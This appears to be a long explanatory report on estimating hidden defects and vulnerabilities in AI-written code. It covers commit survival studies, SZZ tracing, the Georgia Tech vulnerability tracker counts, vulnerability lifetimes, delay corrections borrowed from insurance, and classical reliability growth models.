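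Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and likewise found no clear difference in the overall rate of change. For corrective changes, the hazard ratio was 0.68 when they sorted commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used AI models. Neither ratio was statistically significant.

Sorting commits by keyword can mislabel them. One commit, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style", restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The keyword rules counted it as a bug fix because of the first word, while two of the three AI models classified it as an improvement to existing code. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the keyword rules scored 0.38 against human labels. The AI models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as two people did with each other.

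This weakens Xia and Miller's result less than it might seem. Their own classifier scored 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, so it is not much like the poor keyword rules that gave 0.68, and the better classifiers gave 1.37, which is fairly close to 1.49. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found a similar figure with a different method. But when Rahman and colleagues corrected for the AI models' sorting errors, fixes made up about a quarter of the commits that changed agents' code and about the same share of those that changed human code. AI-written code seems more likely than not to have a somewhat higher rate of fixes, but equal rates are still quite possible.

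### Tracing a fix back to its cause

All this work depends on linking a fix to the code that made it necessary. The usual method is SZZ, named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It finds the lines that a bug-fixing commit changed or removed, looks up which earlier commit last touched them, and treats that earlier commit as the cause.

SZZ fails when the mistake was to leave something out. The function for renewing yearly plans, which stops with an error on 29 February, needs two more lines:

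```python
def renewal_date(start):
    if start.month == 2 and start.day == 29:
        return start.replace(year=start.year + 1, day=28)
    return start.replace(year=start.year + 1)
```

The fix deletes no lines, so SZZ has none to trace. A survival analysis of lines would also miss the fix, because the original line would count as unchanged.

In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 artificial project histories with a known cause for each bug, and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. The best configuration was right in 164 histories. A rule that always picks the second commit was right in 160, though the two sets of histories differed. In the 14 histories where the bug was an omission and the fix only added code, none of the tools named a cause. Higo and colleagues deliberately included many awkward cases, so the tools probably do better on ordinary projects.

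These errors can distort a comparison between AI and people. If an agent reformats a faulty line that a person wrote, a simple version of SZZ will identify the agent's commit as the cause, and a person who reformats an agent's faulty line can be blamed in the same way. Missing code may distort the comparison more. If AI-written functions leave out more error handling than human-written ones, as Improta and colleagues suspect, repairs would often only add lines, and methods that trace changed lines would undercount AI defects more than human ones.

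### From fixes to a forecast

Each confirmed fix shows that a defect existed and surfaced, so a forecaster can use these fixes to set a lower limit on the number of defects and get some idea of when they surface. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. But some early fixes may be part of the original task. Rahman and colleagues found that when Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days, and in 14 of the 20 cases they examined, the change continued the same task or started the next one in a series.

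It's harder to infer the number of defects from the rate of fixes. If AI-written code needs 1.5 times as many fixes as human code, it could have 1.5 times as many defects, surfacing equally fast, or three times as many, surfacing at half the speed, perhaps because fewer people use or read the code. It could also have the same number of defects, surfacing 1.5 times as fast because agents keep returning to their own work. This last possibility is plausible, since agents made 70% of the confirmed fixes to their own pull requests in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

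Code that nobody has changed is even harder to interpret. It may be sound, unused or unexamined. Project histories record edits but not use, so a survival curve can't separate these cases. If AI-written code lasts longer than human code, it may be better, or people may just be leaving it alone.

The studies also cover a short period. Xia and Miller followed code for at most thirteen months, which is too short for most of the rare defects that Adams found at IBM to show up unless a program has a great many users. A year-long study can also only cover agents that are at least a year old. To forecast the defects of current agents, we have to assume either that their code ages like their predecessors' code or that it differs in some known way.

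## How many vulnerabilities have been traced to AI-written code, and how many are still to come?

By 24 March 2026, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had traced 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code. They think the true number was five to ten times higher, because much AI-written code carries no sign of its origin. Both figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. If vulnerabilities in AI-written code stay hidden as long as those in older software have, only about one in nine introduced during a year will have been found by the end of that year.

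### From a published vulnerability back to an AI tool

When somebody reports a vulnerability in public software, the maintainers usually publish an *advisory* that describes the problem and the affected versions. Many advisories carry a *CVE* number, a public identifier for one vulnerability. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by the university's Systems Software & Security Lab, starts from these advisories and works backwards. Vibe Security Radar does this in six steps:

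1. Load all the advisories from two large public databases.
2. Follow links in the US National Vulnerability Database to the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
3. If there is no link, search GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.
4. Use SZZ-style tracing to find the earlier commits that last touched the faulty lines.
5. Check those commits for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
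6. Have an AI model work out what went wrong and decide whether the AI-assisted commit introduced it.

One case concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people control through chat apps. It was supposed to accept messages only from approved senders, but the code that handled the chat service Feishu also compared senders' display names with the list of approved IDs. Anyone could get past this check by changing their display name to an approved ID. The tracker lists Claude Code as the tool behind the faulty commit.

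The sixth step removes commits that the tracing wrongly identifies as the source of a vulnerability. Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of a quick first screening at about 80%, so a second model searches the project's history before a case counts as confirmed. In an earlier version of *Vibe Security Radar*, three models voted on each case instead.

The team calls its total a strict lower bound, which is true only if few of the confirmed cases are wrong. Some could be, because a co-author line applies to a whole commit and a person may have written the faulty part. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for AI agents in the commits that repair vulnerabilities. It treats its matches only as candidates, because developers fill in commit records themselves and a tool can share its name with a person.

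The tracing probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes. SZZ misses fixes that only add lines, and *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers mostly remove vulnerabilities by adding code, such as input checks. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searches for commit messages in which developers blame an AI tool for a problem they are fixing, so it needs neither tracing nor signatures. The search covered 17 tools and returned 914 commits to inspect, but it can only find cases where the developer knew that AI was responsible and wrote it down.

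### The count so far

The tracker covers advisories from May 2025 onwards. By 20 March 2026, it had 74 confirmed cases among 43,849 advisories. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 for 2025 and 56 for the first months of 2026, and rates 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high risk. The monthly count was 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. By 24 March, the total was 78 among 46,831 advisories.

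Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. GitHub Copilot had four, Devin two, and Cursor and a tool called Aether one each. These counts can't be used to rank the tools by safety, because Claude Code is very widely used and always signs its commits, whereas Copilot's suggestions within a line of code leave no trace.

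The steep rise is also hard to interpret. People were certainly producing more AI-written code, but the number of published vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people look for them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the general increase in CVEs to organisations clearing backlogs and to researchers examining projects they used to ignore. Five of the ten newest cases on the tracker in late March were in OpenClaw, so a burst of attention to one project can noticeably change a month's total.

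### Known vulnerabilities that nobody has linked to AI

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, estimates that the true number of published cases is five to ten times the number it detects, or roughly 400 to 700. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that he bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories. Its developers relied heavily on AI but had removed most of the AI signatures, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

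This is a rough guess based on an unusual project. If AI wrote the faulty code in all 300 cases, OpenClaw alone would account for around half of the estimated total. The other 54 or so confirmed cases would then represent 100 to 400 real ones, a twofold to sevenfold undercount outside OpenClaw. Developers elsewhere may remove signatures less often or use more tools that never leave any.

Some known vulnerabilities never get an advisory. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a restricted model to search their software for flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Some of the other findings may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws not yet repaired, but a public count misses any real flaws among them.

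Dividing 74 by 43,849 to get 0.17% doesn't give a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI, because only 24% of the advisories come with a fix that the team can trace, and a case without a signature may still involve AI. Zhao told The Register that such a low share isn't credible, since Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, and blamed blind spots in detection. The share is also low because most of the vulnerabilities published in those months were probably years old.

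### How long vulnerabilities stay hidden

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough measurement of vulnerability lifetimes. It linked 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects to the commits that fixed them and estimated how long each vulnerability had been in the code. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days.

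To estimate when each vulnerability was introduced, Alexopoulos and colleagues traced the lines changed by its fix, and the lines next to any code the fix added, back to earlier commits. They then averaged those commits' dates, giving more weight to commits that came up more often. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were already known. Individual estimates were often wrong by two years or more, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long.

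The lifetimes roughly follow an *exponential distribution*, so a vulnerability that is still hidden has about the same chance of surfacing in any given month, regardless of how long it has been there. About 10% of those in the study lasted less than 188 days, and about 10% lasted more than 3,520 days (9.6 years).

Other studies give different averages, partly because they count different things:

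- GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) also arrived at about four years, with a method that probably makes the time look too long.
- *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) puts the average for 549 Android vulnerabilities between 2.4 and 3.7 years, depending on which of the traced lines was at fault.
- Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed about 124,000 bugs of all kinds in the Linux kernel and found an average of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7.

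Alexopoulos and colleagues found that kernel vulnerabilities with a CVE had an average lifetime of 4.7 years, more than twice Qu's figure for all kernel bugs. One likely reason is that developers catch many bugs before the next release, and those never get a CVE.

With an average of four years, only about 22% of the vulnerabilities that surface in a typical month would be less than a year old. That makes it possible to check whether 74 is a surprisingly small number. Suppose Claude Code had written 4% of all commits for the whole of the previous year, and that its commits were exactly as likely as any others to introduce a vulnerability. The tracker should then have found

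43,849 × 0.24 × 0.22 × 0.04 ≈ 93 cases,

where 0.24 is the share of advisories with a traceable fix. The real expectation is lower, since Claude Code's share was well below 4% for most of that year. The actual count for all tools together is therefore not strikingly low, and it is weak evidence on whether signed AI commits are safer or more dangerous than others.

### How insurers correct for delay

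Insurers set money aside for claims from accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet, which they call *incurred but not reported*. They estimate the number of these claims from older years, for which most claims have already arrived. If 60% of the claims from past years came in within the first year, and 48 have come in from the latest year, the insurer expects 48 ÷ 0.6 = 80 in total and sets money aside for the other 32.

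The same correction works for defects. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 defects enter released code every month for 12 months, and that their hidden time is exponential with an average of 48 months, close to what Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. A defect from the first day has had a year to surface and has a 22% chance of having done so. One from the middle of the year has a 12% chance, and one from the last day has almost none. Averaging over the whole year gives

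**share surfaced = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))**

where *m* is the average hidden time and *T* is the length of the period, both in months. With *m* = 48 and *T* = 12, the share is 1 − 4 × (1 − e^(−0.25)), or 11.5%. About 138 of the 1,200 defects have surfaced, so an observer who knows only the 138 has to multiply by about 8.7 to get the true number.

The table repeats the calculation for an average hidden time of 12 months. The last row assumes that no new defects enter after the first year.

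| | Average of 48 months | Average of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaced by the end of the year | 138 | 441 |
| Still hidden | 1,062 | 759 |
| Multiplier | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Average time that the surfaced defects were hidden | 3.8 months | 3.4 months |
| Surfacing in the following year | 235 | 479 |

The 138 observed defects could therefore come from a total of 1,200 or of about 376. Their ages would hardly help to tell which. In both cases, defects found in the first year have been hidden for less than four months on average, because none could have been hidden for more than a year.

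Qu's data contain the same distortion. Kernel bugs introduced in 2010 took an average of 9.9 years to find and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8 years, but as Qu notes, a bug from 2022 can't have been hidden for ten years yet. Qu prefers to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%, and considers that real progress. But the 69% is a share of only the 2022 bugs found so far, so it will fall as others are found. The 0% may also be too low, because Qu relies on a label that developers add to a fix to name the commit at fault, and they probably seldom used it in 2010 and 2011.

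The calculation also shows that a rising monthly count is normal even when the same number of defects enters every month. In the example with an average of 48 months, about one defect surfaces in the first month and 21 in the twelfth. The tracker's jump from 6 to 35 in two months is much too steep to come from this effect alone.

The multiplier is larger when the output of new code is growing, because a larger share of the defects are recent. If the same 1,200 defects entered at a rate that doubled every three months, only about 83 would have surfaced by the end of the year, and the multiplier would be about 14.5.

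Multiplying Zhao's 400 to 700 published cases by 2.7 gives a total of roughly 1,100 to 1,900, while multiplying by 8.7 gives roughly 3,500 to 6,100. These totals mainly show how much the answer depends on the delay. AI-written code did not enter codebases at a steady rate over exactly one year, and both inputs are uncertain.

### Delays in human code and in AI-written code

Insurers can estimate reporting delays from old claims that resemble the new ones. They need similar claims because these delays vary a lot with the kind of insurance and the kind of loss, as study material from the Society of Actuaries explains. Coding agents haven't been in wide use long enough to provide a complete history, so a forecaster has to use the reporting delays for vulnerabilities in code that people wrote.

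The multiplier depends heavily on the code. Among the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, the average lifetime of a vulnerability ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In the example above, the multiplier would be 4.8 with Chromium's average and 18 with Tcpdump's.

None of those projects is much like a typical new AI-written program. All 11 are written mainly in C or C++, and each had at least 100 CVEs, so security researchers had been studying them closely. Seven of the ten newest cases on the Georgia Tech tracker were in TypeScript, a language mostly used for web applications. Vulnerabilities may last much longer in a small application with few users than in Chromium. But mistakes that models repeat across many projects may surface sooner.

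Measured lifetimes also cover only vulnerabilities that people eventually found. The correction therefore estimates how many people will find, and excludes those that will stay hidden or disappear when someone rewrites the code. If people discard AI-written programs sooner, more of their defects will disappear before anyone finds them.

The biggest change since 2022 is that AI tools now help find vulnerabilities. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Code to find several serious ones in the Linux kernel, including one that had been hidden for 23 years (*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*). Joos reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July, around five times the monthly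 record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The Georgia Tech counts from March predate nearly all of this.

Better detection shortens the time that vulnerabilities stay hidden, but their measured lifetimes can rise at first. Alexopoulos and colleagues explain this using the example of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. A new tool first uncovers many very old mistakes, which raises the average age of the vulnerabilities being fixed. Once those are gone, it catches new mistakes soon after they are introduced, and the average falls. They did not find this pattern in Linux after fuzzers arrived, possibly because new fuzzing techniques kept uncovering more old mistakes. Beale reported that the age of security defects repaired in the Linux kernel rose in 2026, which looks like the initial rise in this pattern.

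A forecaster who relied on recent lifetimes could therefore conclude that vulnerabilities are staying hidden longer just as they begin to be found sooner. In the hypothetical example, where defects stay hidden for 48 months on average, 1,062 are still hidden after a year. If better bug-finding tools then cut the average to 12 months, about 671 of them would surface in the following year instead of 235. How much this speeds up discovery in AI-written code depends on where people apply the new tools, and so far they have concentrated on widely used software such as Linux.

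## How do reliability growth models predict failures still to come?

Reliability growth models can forecast near-term failures fairly accurately if people keep using and repairing the program in the same way. They estimate the number of hidden defects poorly, partly because of their formulas and partly because early failures provide little information about that number.

### Equal defects, repaired one at a time

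Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with *N* defects and that each one causes failures at random moments, at the same average rate φ (phi) per hour of running time. As soon as a defect causes its first failure, programmers remove it without adding another. The program's failure rate is therefore Nφ at first and (N − 1)φ after one repair. Just before failure number *i* it is

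**λᵢ = (N − i + 1) × φ**

With N = 100 and φ = 0.01, the program initially fails once an hour on average. After 50 repairs, it fails once every two hours.

Nobody knows N or φ in advance, so engineers look for the values that would make the observed gaps between failures most probable. This is the method of *maximum likelihood*, and Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, works out the equations for this model and several others. For any given N, the best φ is

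**φ = n ÷ (N × t₁ + (N − 1) × t₂ + … + (N − n + 1) × tₙ)**

where *n* is the number of failures so far and t₁ to tₙ are the gaps before each one. The sum in brackets counts every hour once for each defect still present, so φ is the number of failures per defect-hour. A computer then searches for the best N.

Suppose a program has failed ten times, after gaps of 8, 7, 10, 9, 12, 8, 11, 10, 12 and 13 hours. The best fit is N = 25 defects in total, so 15 remain. The table shows how the estimates change if only the last gap is different.

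| Last gap | Estimated N | Estimated initial failure rate (Nφ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 17 | 0.134 per hour |
| 13 hours | 25 | 0.124 per hour |
| 8 hours | 47 | 0.117 per hour |
| 3 hours | Infinite | 0.111 per hour |

A single gap between failures can move the estimate of N from 17 to infinity, while the initial failure rate changes by only about a fifth. The estimate becomes infinite whenever the gaps don't tend to lengthen overall, because the repairs then seem to have made no difference.

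Littlewood and Sofer explain why estimates of N are so unstable in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*. In this model, the failure rate plotted against the number of repairs is a straight line that starts at Nφ and reaches zero after N repairs. Early failures give a good idea of where the line starts, but a small error in its slope greatly changes where it reaches zero.

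They found the same instability in failure records from real programs. For one program, the estimate of N stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. For another, the best estimate from the 25th failure onwards was always that programmers had just removed the last defect, but the program kept failing.

### Why early failures can't fix the total

The Goel-Okumoto model describes the expected number of failures by time *t*, written m(t), instead of the individual gaps. It assumes that new failures arrive in proportion to the number of defects left. If *a* is the expected total and *b* is the rate at which each remaining defect surfaces, then

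**dm/dt = b × (a − m)**

and, starting from no failures at time zero, the solution is

**m(t) = a × (1 − e^(−bt))**

The curve rises steeply at first and levels off at *a*. Abdel-Ghaly shows that the Jelinski-Moranda model leads to the same curve if N is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent events) with average *a*. The rate *b* then corresponds to φ.

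Suppose one program has an expected total of 100 defects, each surfacing at a rate of b = 0.01 per hour, and another has an expected total of 1,000, each surfacing at b = 0.001 per hour.

| Hours | Expected failures with a = 100, b = 0.01 | Expected failures with a = 1,000, b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 95.2 |
| 300 | 95.0 | 259.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 632.1 |

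After 10 hours, the expected counts differ by half a failure, while chance typically moves such a count up or down by about three. The expected counts are so close because 1 − e^(−bt) is almost equal to *bt* when *bt* is small, which makes m(t) almost equal to *abt*. We can therefore estimate the product *ab*, which is the initial failure rate, from early failures, but we can't estimate *a* and *b* separately until the curve bends.

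Seeing the bend takes more failures than one might think. For any given *b*, the maximum likelihood estimate of the total is

**a = n ÷ (1 − e^(−bT))**

where *n* is the number of failures by time *T*. Suppose there have been 40 failures in 50 hours. With b = 0.01, the estimated total is 102, and with b = 0.001 it is 820. To choose between them, an engineer has to look at when the 40 failures came. If the total is 102, about 22.5 of them should fall in the first 25 hours, and if it is 820, about 20.2 should. Chance moves that number by about three, so even 40 failures are weak evidence on whether 62 defects remain or 780.

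A model can forecast the next few failures well even when its estimate of the total is uncertain. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) fitted a related model, in which *b* rises over time, to a published failure record called IBM Entry. The first 14 days contained 30 failures. The fitted curve predicted 19.1 more in the following week, and 16 occurred, a difference well within the range of chance. The same curve levels off at about 99 failures, but the record stops at 46, so nobody can tell from it whether 99 was right.

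The curve also bends from speeding up to slowing down at day 14.6, just after the data used to fit it end. Huynh warns that a feature like this can correctly describe the fitted curve without being true of the program. In a test on 200 simulated records deliberately close to a borderline case, one procedure for inferring the true number of bends gave a single definite answer for 22 records, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

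### Defects that differ in failure rate

Littlewood and Sofer noticed that programs nearly always failed sooner than the Jelinski-Moranda model predicted. They refitted the model using Bayesian statistics, which averages over many plausible parameter values instead of picking the single best ones. This improved the predictions for every program they analysed, but most of the predictions were still too optimistic, so the model's assumptions had to be partly wrong.

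A reliability growth model that assumes all defects cause failures equally often can underestimate the failures still to come. If some defects cause failures much more often than others, they tend to surface first, and repairing them lowers the failure rate a lot. Later repairs remove defects that cause failures less often, so the failure rate falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A straight line fitted to this curve reaches zero too soon.

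Littlewood's own model, published in 1981, gives each defect its own failure rate. The rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape α (alpha) and scale β (beta), so that the average rate at the start is α/β. A defect that has stayed hidden for a long time is probably one of the rarer ones. After *t* hours, the average rate among the defects still hidden has fallen to α/(β + t), and the failure rate just before failure number *i* is

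**λᵢ = (N − i + 1) × α ÷ (β + t)**

With α = 1 and β = 100 hours, the average rate per defect starts at 0.01 per hour and falls to 0.001 after 900 hours. The program has become more reliable both because it has fewer defects and because those left rarely cause failures. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) points out that this model approaches Jelinski and Moranda's as the differences between defects disappear.

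An earlier model by Littlewood and Verrall leaves out N altogether. It treats the gap before failure *i* as random, with an average of

**(β₁ + β₂ × i) ÷ (α − 1)**

when α is greater than 1. Each repair lengthens the expected gap by the same amount if β₂ is positive. A negative β₂ describes a program that is getting worse, which the Jelinski-Moranda model can't represent. This model forecasts when the program will next fail without estimating how many defects are left.

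The Musa-Okumoto model has no fixed total either. It assumes that each failure and repair lowers the failure rate by about the same percentage, and Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, notes its close relation to an older model by Moranda in which every step is exactly the same percentage. If λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ (theta) sets the size of the reduction, then

**dm/dt = λ₀ × e^(−θm)**

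and the solution is

**m(t) = ln(1 + λ₀θt) ÷ θ**

With θ = 0.02, each failure lowers the rate by about 2%. The logarithm grows more and more slowly but without limit, so the expected number of failures does too. That can't be true of a finite program that nobody changes. It may still be a good approximation over any realistic period when defects differ as widely as those Adams measured at IBM, where the most troublesome kind caused failures about 3,000 times as often as the rarest.

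The next table compares three models that start at one failure per hour. The Goel-Okumoto and Littlewood models both start with 100 defects, with an average initial rate of 0.01 failures per hour per defect.

| Model | Failures by 10 hours | By 100 hours | By 1,000 hours | By 10,000 hours | Average time between failures at 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 9.5 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 22,000 hours |
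| Littlewood | 9.1 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 121 hours |
| Musa-Okumoto | 9.1 | 55 | 152 | 265 | 21 hours |

The first ten hours of data are not enough to choose between these models, yet their forecasts for 1,000 hours range from a program that almost never fails to one that fails more than once a day. Most classical models assume a finite total number of failures, according to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a paper on predicting outages of machine-learning services. An engineer who fits one of them will therefore always get an estimate of the remaining defects, but that estimate may depend more on the model's formula than on the observed failures.

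### A worst case that needs no failure data

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield work out the highest failure rate a program could have if it started with N defects and has run for a time T, instead of estimating the rate from past failures.

A defect that causes failures at rate λ has a chance of e^(−λT) of staying hidden for that long. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after time T is therefore

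**λ × e^(−λT)**

A defect's contribution is small when λ is high, because the defect has almost certainly surfaced and been removed. It is also small when λ is low, because the defect rarely causes a failure. The table gives this contribution after 10,000 hours.

| Average time to a failure from this defect | Chance that it is still hidden | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
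| 10,000 hours | 37% | 36.8 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1.0 |

To find the worst case, differentiate with respect to λ. The result is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. At that point the contribution is 1/(eT), where *e* is about 2.718, and no other failure rate gives a higher one. Adding up N defects gives

**expected failure rate after time T ≤ N ÷ (eT)**

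For N = 100 and T = 10,000 hours, the limit is 100 ÷ 27,183, or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which is about one failure every 272 hours. Ten times as much running time would reduce the limit to a tenth of that rate.

The bound depends on these assumptions:

- Someone has a sound estimate of N from another source, such as the usual number of defects per thousand lines.
- The way people use the program stays the same, so each defect keeps its failure rate.
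- Programmers detect and correct each defect at its first failure.
- Removing one defect does not change the failure rates of the others.

Bishop and Bloomfield also consider cases where some of these assumptions fail. If programmers need to see *d* failures before they can find the defect, the limit becomes *d* times as high, so needing three failures would raise it to 0.011 per hour in the example. If a repair introduces a new defect, the running time for that defect is counted from the repair, which matters less the longer the program runs. If people use different parts of the program at different times, the failure rate can jump above the limit whenever they start on a new part, but the limit should hold again after they have used all the parts for long enough. These results do not cover an attacker who searches for the input that triggers a rare defect.

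The worst case occurs only if every defect has the same failure rate, 1/T, which is very unlikely. If the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, the expected failure rate is about 4.2 times lower than the limit, or 0.0009 per hour in the example. An error in N can easily have a larger effect. Two detectors differed tenfold in how much of the same AI-written code they flagged, and a tenfold error in N changes the limit tenfold.

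Real failure records roughly agree with the bound. In an experiment with 31 known defects and controlled inputs, most times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new defect. For a telephone exchange system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, though it dropped when engineers installed the system at new sites. But for this system and two others, Bishop and Bloomfield didn't know N and assumed it was about 1.5 times the number of defects found, a count that an engineer making a forecast at release would not have had.

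They could tighten the limit by measuring the initial failure rate and assuming that the defects' failure rates follow a gamma distribution. For the telephone exchange, this predicted a fall from about one failure a day to about one a year, which was correct to within a factor of three. This version is less safe if the way people use the program changes. Bishop and Bloomfield later obtained another less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that defects' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested.

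### How to check a model's predictions

A model can fit past failures closely and still predict badly. In February 2025, Derek Jones wrote to a system safety mailing list that many papers compare how well models fit old data. Jones reported finding none that compare the predicted time to the next failure with the actual time. Littlewood (2025) replied in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* that methods for making this comparison had existed for about forty years.

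An engineer can check a model's predictions against a record of past failures. The engineer fits the model to the first 20 failures, predicts the time until the next one, compares the prediction with what happened, and then repeats this with 21 failures, 22, and so on.

One way to check a model is to calculate, after each failure, the model's predicted probability of a gap that short or shorter. Suppose the model predicted an exponentially distributed gap with an average of 50 hours, and the program failed after 5. The predicted probability of a gap that short was 1 − e^(−5/50), or 9.5%. If the model is sound, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with about a tenth of them below 10%. An overoptimistic model produces too many low ones. A graph of the sorted probabilities, which Littlewood calls a *u-plot*, shows this bias.

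The same graph can improve the next forecast. If 30% of past gaps between failures fell in the range the model gave a 10% chance, the engineer can raise that probability to 30% in the next forecast. Littlewood and colleagues called this *recalibration*. It works only if the model keeps making the same kind of error.

Engineers compare two models by how much probability each assigned to what happened. For the 5-hour gap, the model with an average of 50 hours gives a probability density of e^(−5/50)/50, or 0.018 per hour. A model with an average of 10 hours gives e^(−5/10)/10, or 0.061 per hour, which is 3.4 times as high. The product of these ratios over many failures, called the *prequential likelihood ratio*, shows which model has predicted better on that record.

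Both methods require the outcome to be known. They can test a forecast of the next failure within hours or weeks, but they can't test an estimate of N until all the defects have surfaced, and nobody can confirm that they have.

### How well the models have predicted

Abdel-Ghaly used these checks to test about ten models on more than two dozen failure records. The models' accuracy varied so much between records that Abdel-Ghaly concluded no model could be trusted in all cases. An engineer should therefore run several on the project at hand and rely on whichever has been predicting well. Littlewood still recommended this in 2025, and thought the many models published since Abdel-Ghaly's study had brought only very minor gains.

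Jones is more pessimistic. The Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) concludes that no existing model can do better than a worst-case estimate of the chance of a failure in the next hour. One objection is that much of the data comes from testers, who use the program differently from customers because they are trying to find as many defects as possible. A curve fitted to their results may not describe failures in ordinary use. Jones sees more promise in statistics developed for problems such as oil exploration, where companies search for an unknown number of fields of unknown size and tend to find the large ones first.

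Estimating how many parts of a system have defects may be easier than estimating the total number of defects, because each part counts once, however many defects it has. Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating the number of components with defects post-release*, used curve-fitting and capture-recapture to estimate how many parts would have defects after release despite having shown none in testing. They report that the methods worked quite well in their case study.

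Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) made the largest recent comparison, in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*. They took 60 records of failure counts and used the first half of each to predict the second half. For each record, they chose whichever of six classical models best fitted the first half. The median error was 15.5%.

Kim and colleagues' own method had a median error of 11.9% and did better on 38 of the 60 projects, with one tie. It uses a neural network that predicts the next value from the previous eight. Records from past projects are scarce, so they trained the network on artificial ones. They generated 59 curves from four classical formulas, including Goel and Okumoto's, added a little random noise, and kept the curves most similar to the project being predicted. A network trained on real records from other projects had a median error of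 12.6%. Generating more artificial curves did not reliably help.

The improvement is real but may be smaller than it looks. The classical model that best fits the first half is not always the best predictor, so choosing the model by its past predictions, as Littlewood advises, might have narrowed the gap between it and the network. The network also had no examples of defects that keep surfacing indefinitely, as in the Musa-Okumoto model, because all four formulas used to generate the artificial curves level off at a finite total.

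The error percentages also make every method look better at predicting new failures than it is, because they are calculated from the running total, which includes failures that had already happened. Suppose a project has 80 failures by the halfway point and 100 by the end. A halfway forecast of 110 total failures is 10% too high, but it implies 30 new failures when there were 20, which is 50% too many.

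Most of the available records are old, and many cover only a short period. Littlewood and Sofer complained in the early 1980s that companies kept their failure data secret because they feared it would damage confidence in their products, and Littlewood and Jones agree that published data are still scarce. Kim and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from the records how many defects were still undetected when data collection stopped. Even a model that perfectly predicted the second half of all 60 records could therefore be badly wrong about the number of defects left at the end.

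## Do these models hold when the code and the finders keep changing?

Reliability growth models can cope with changing code and better finders, but only with information that most projects don't record. The basic models assume that a program has a fixed set of defects, that people search equally hard throughout, and that repairs add no new defects. The assumption of steady search can fail badly. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, mainly because it was searching with a much better AI model.

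### Does finding vulnerabilities use them up?

If a program has a fixed set of vulnerabilities, every repair leaves fewer to find, so new reports should become rarer. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether this happens.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to test whether reports of new vulnerabilities decline as software ages. The main test covered one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, with 39 to 111 vulnerabilities per version. None showed a clear decline. When Rescorla grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in reports over time. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

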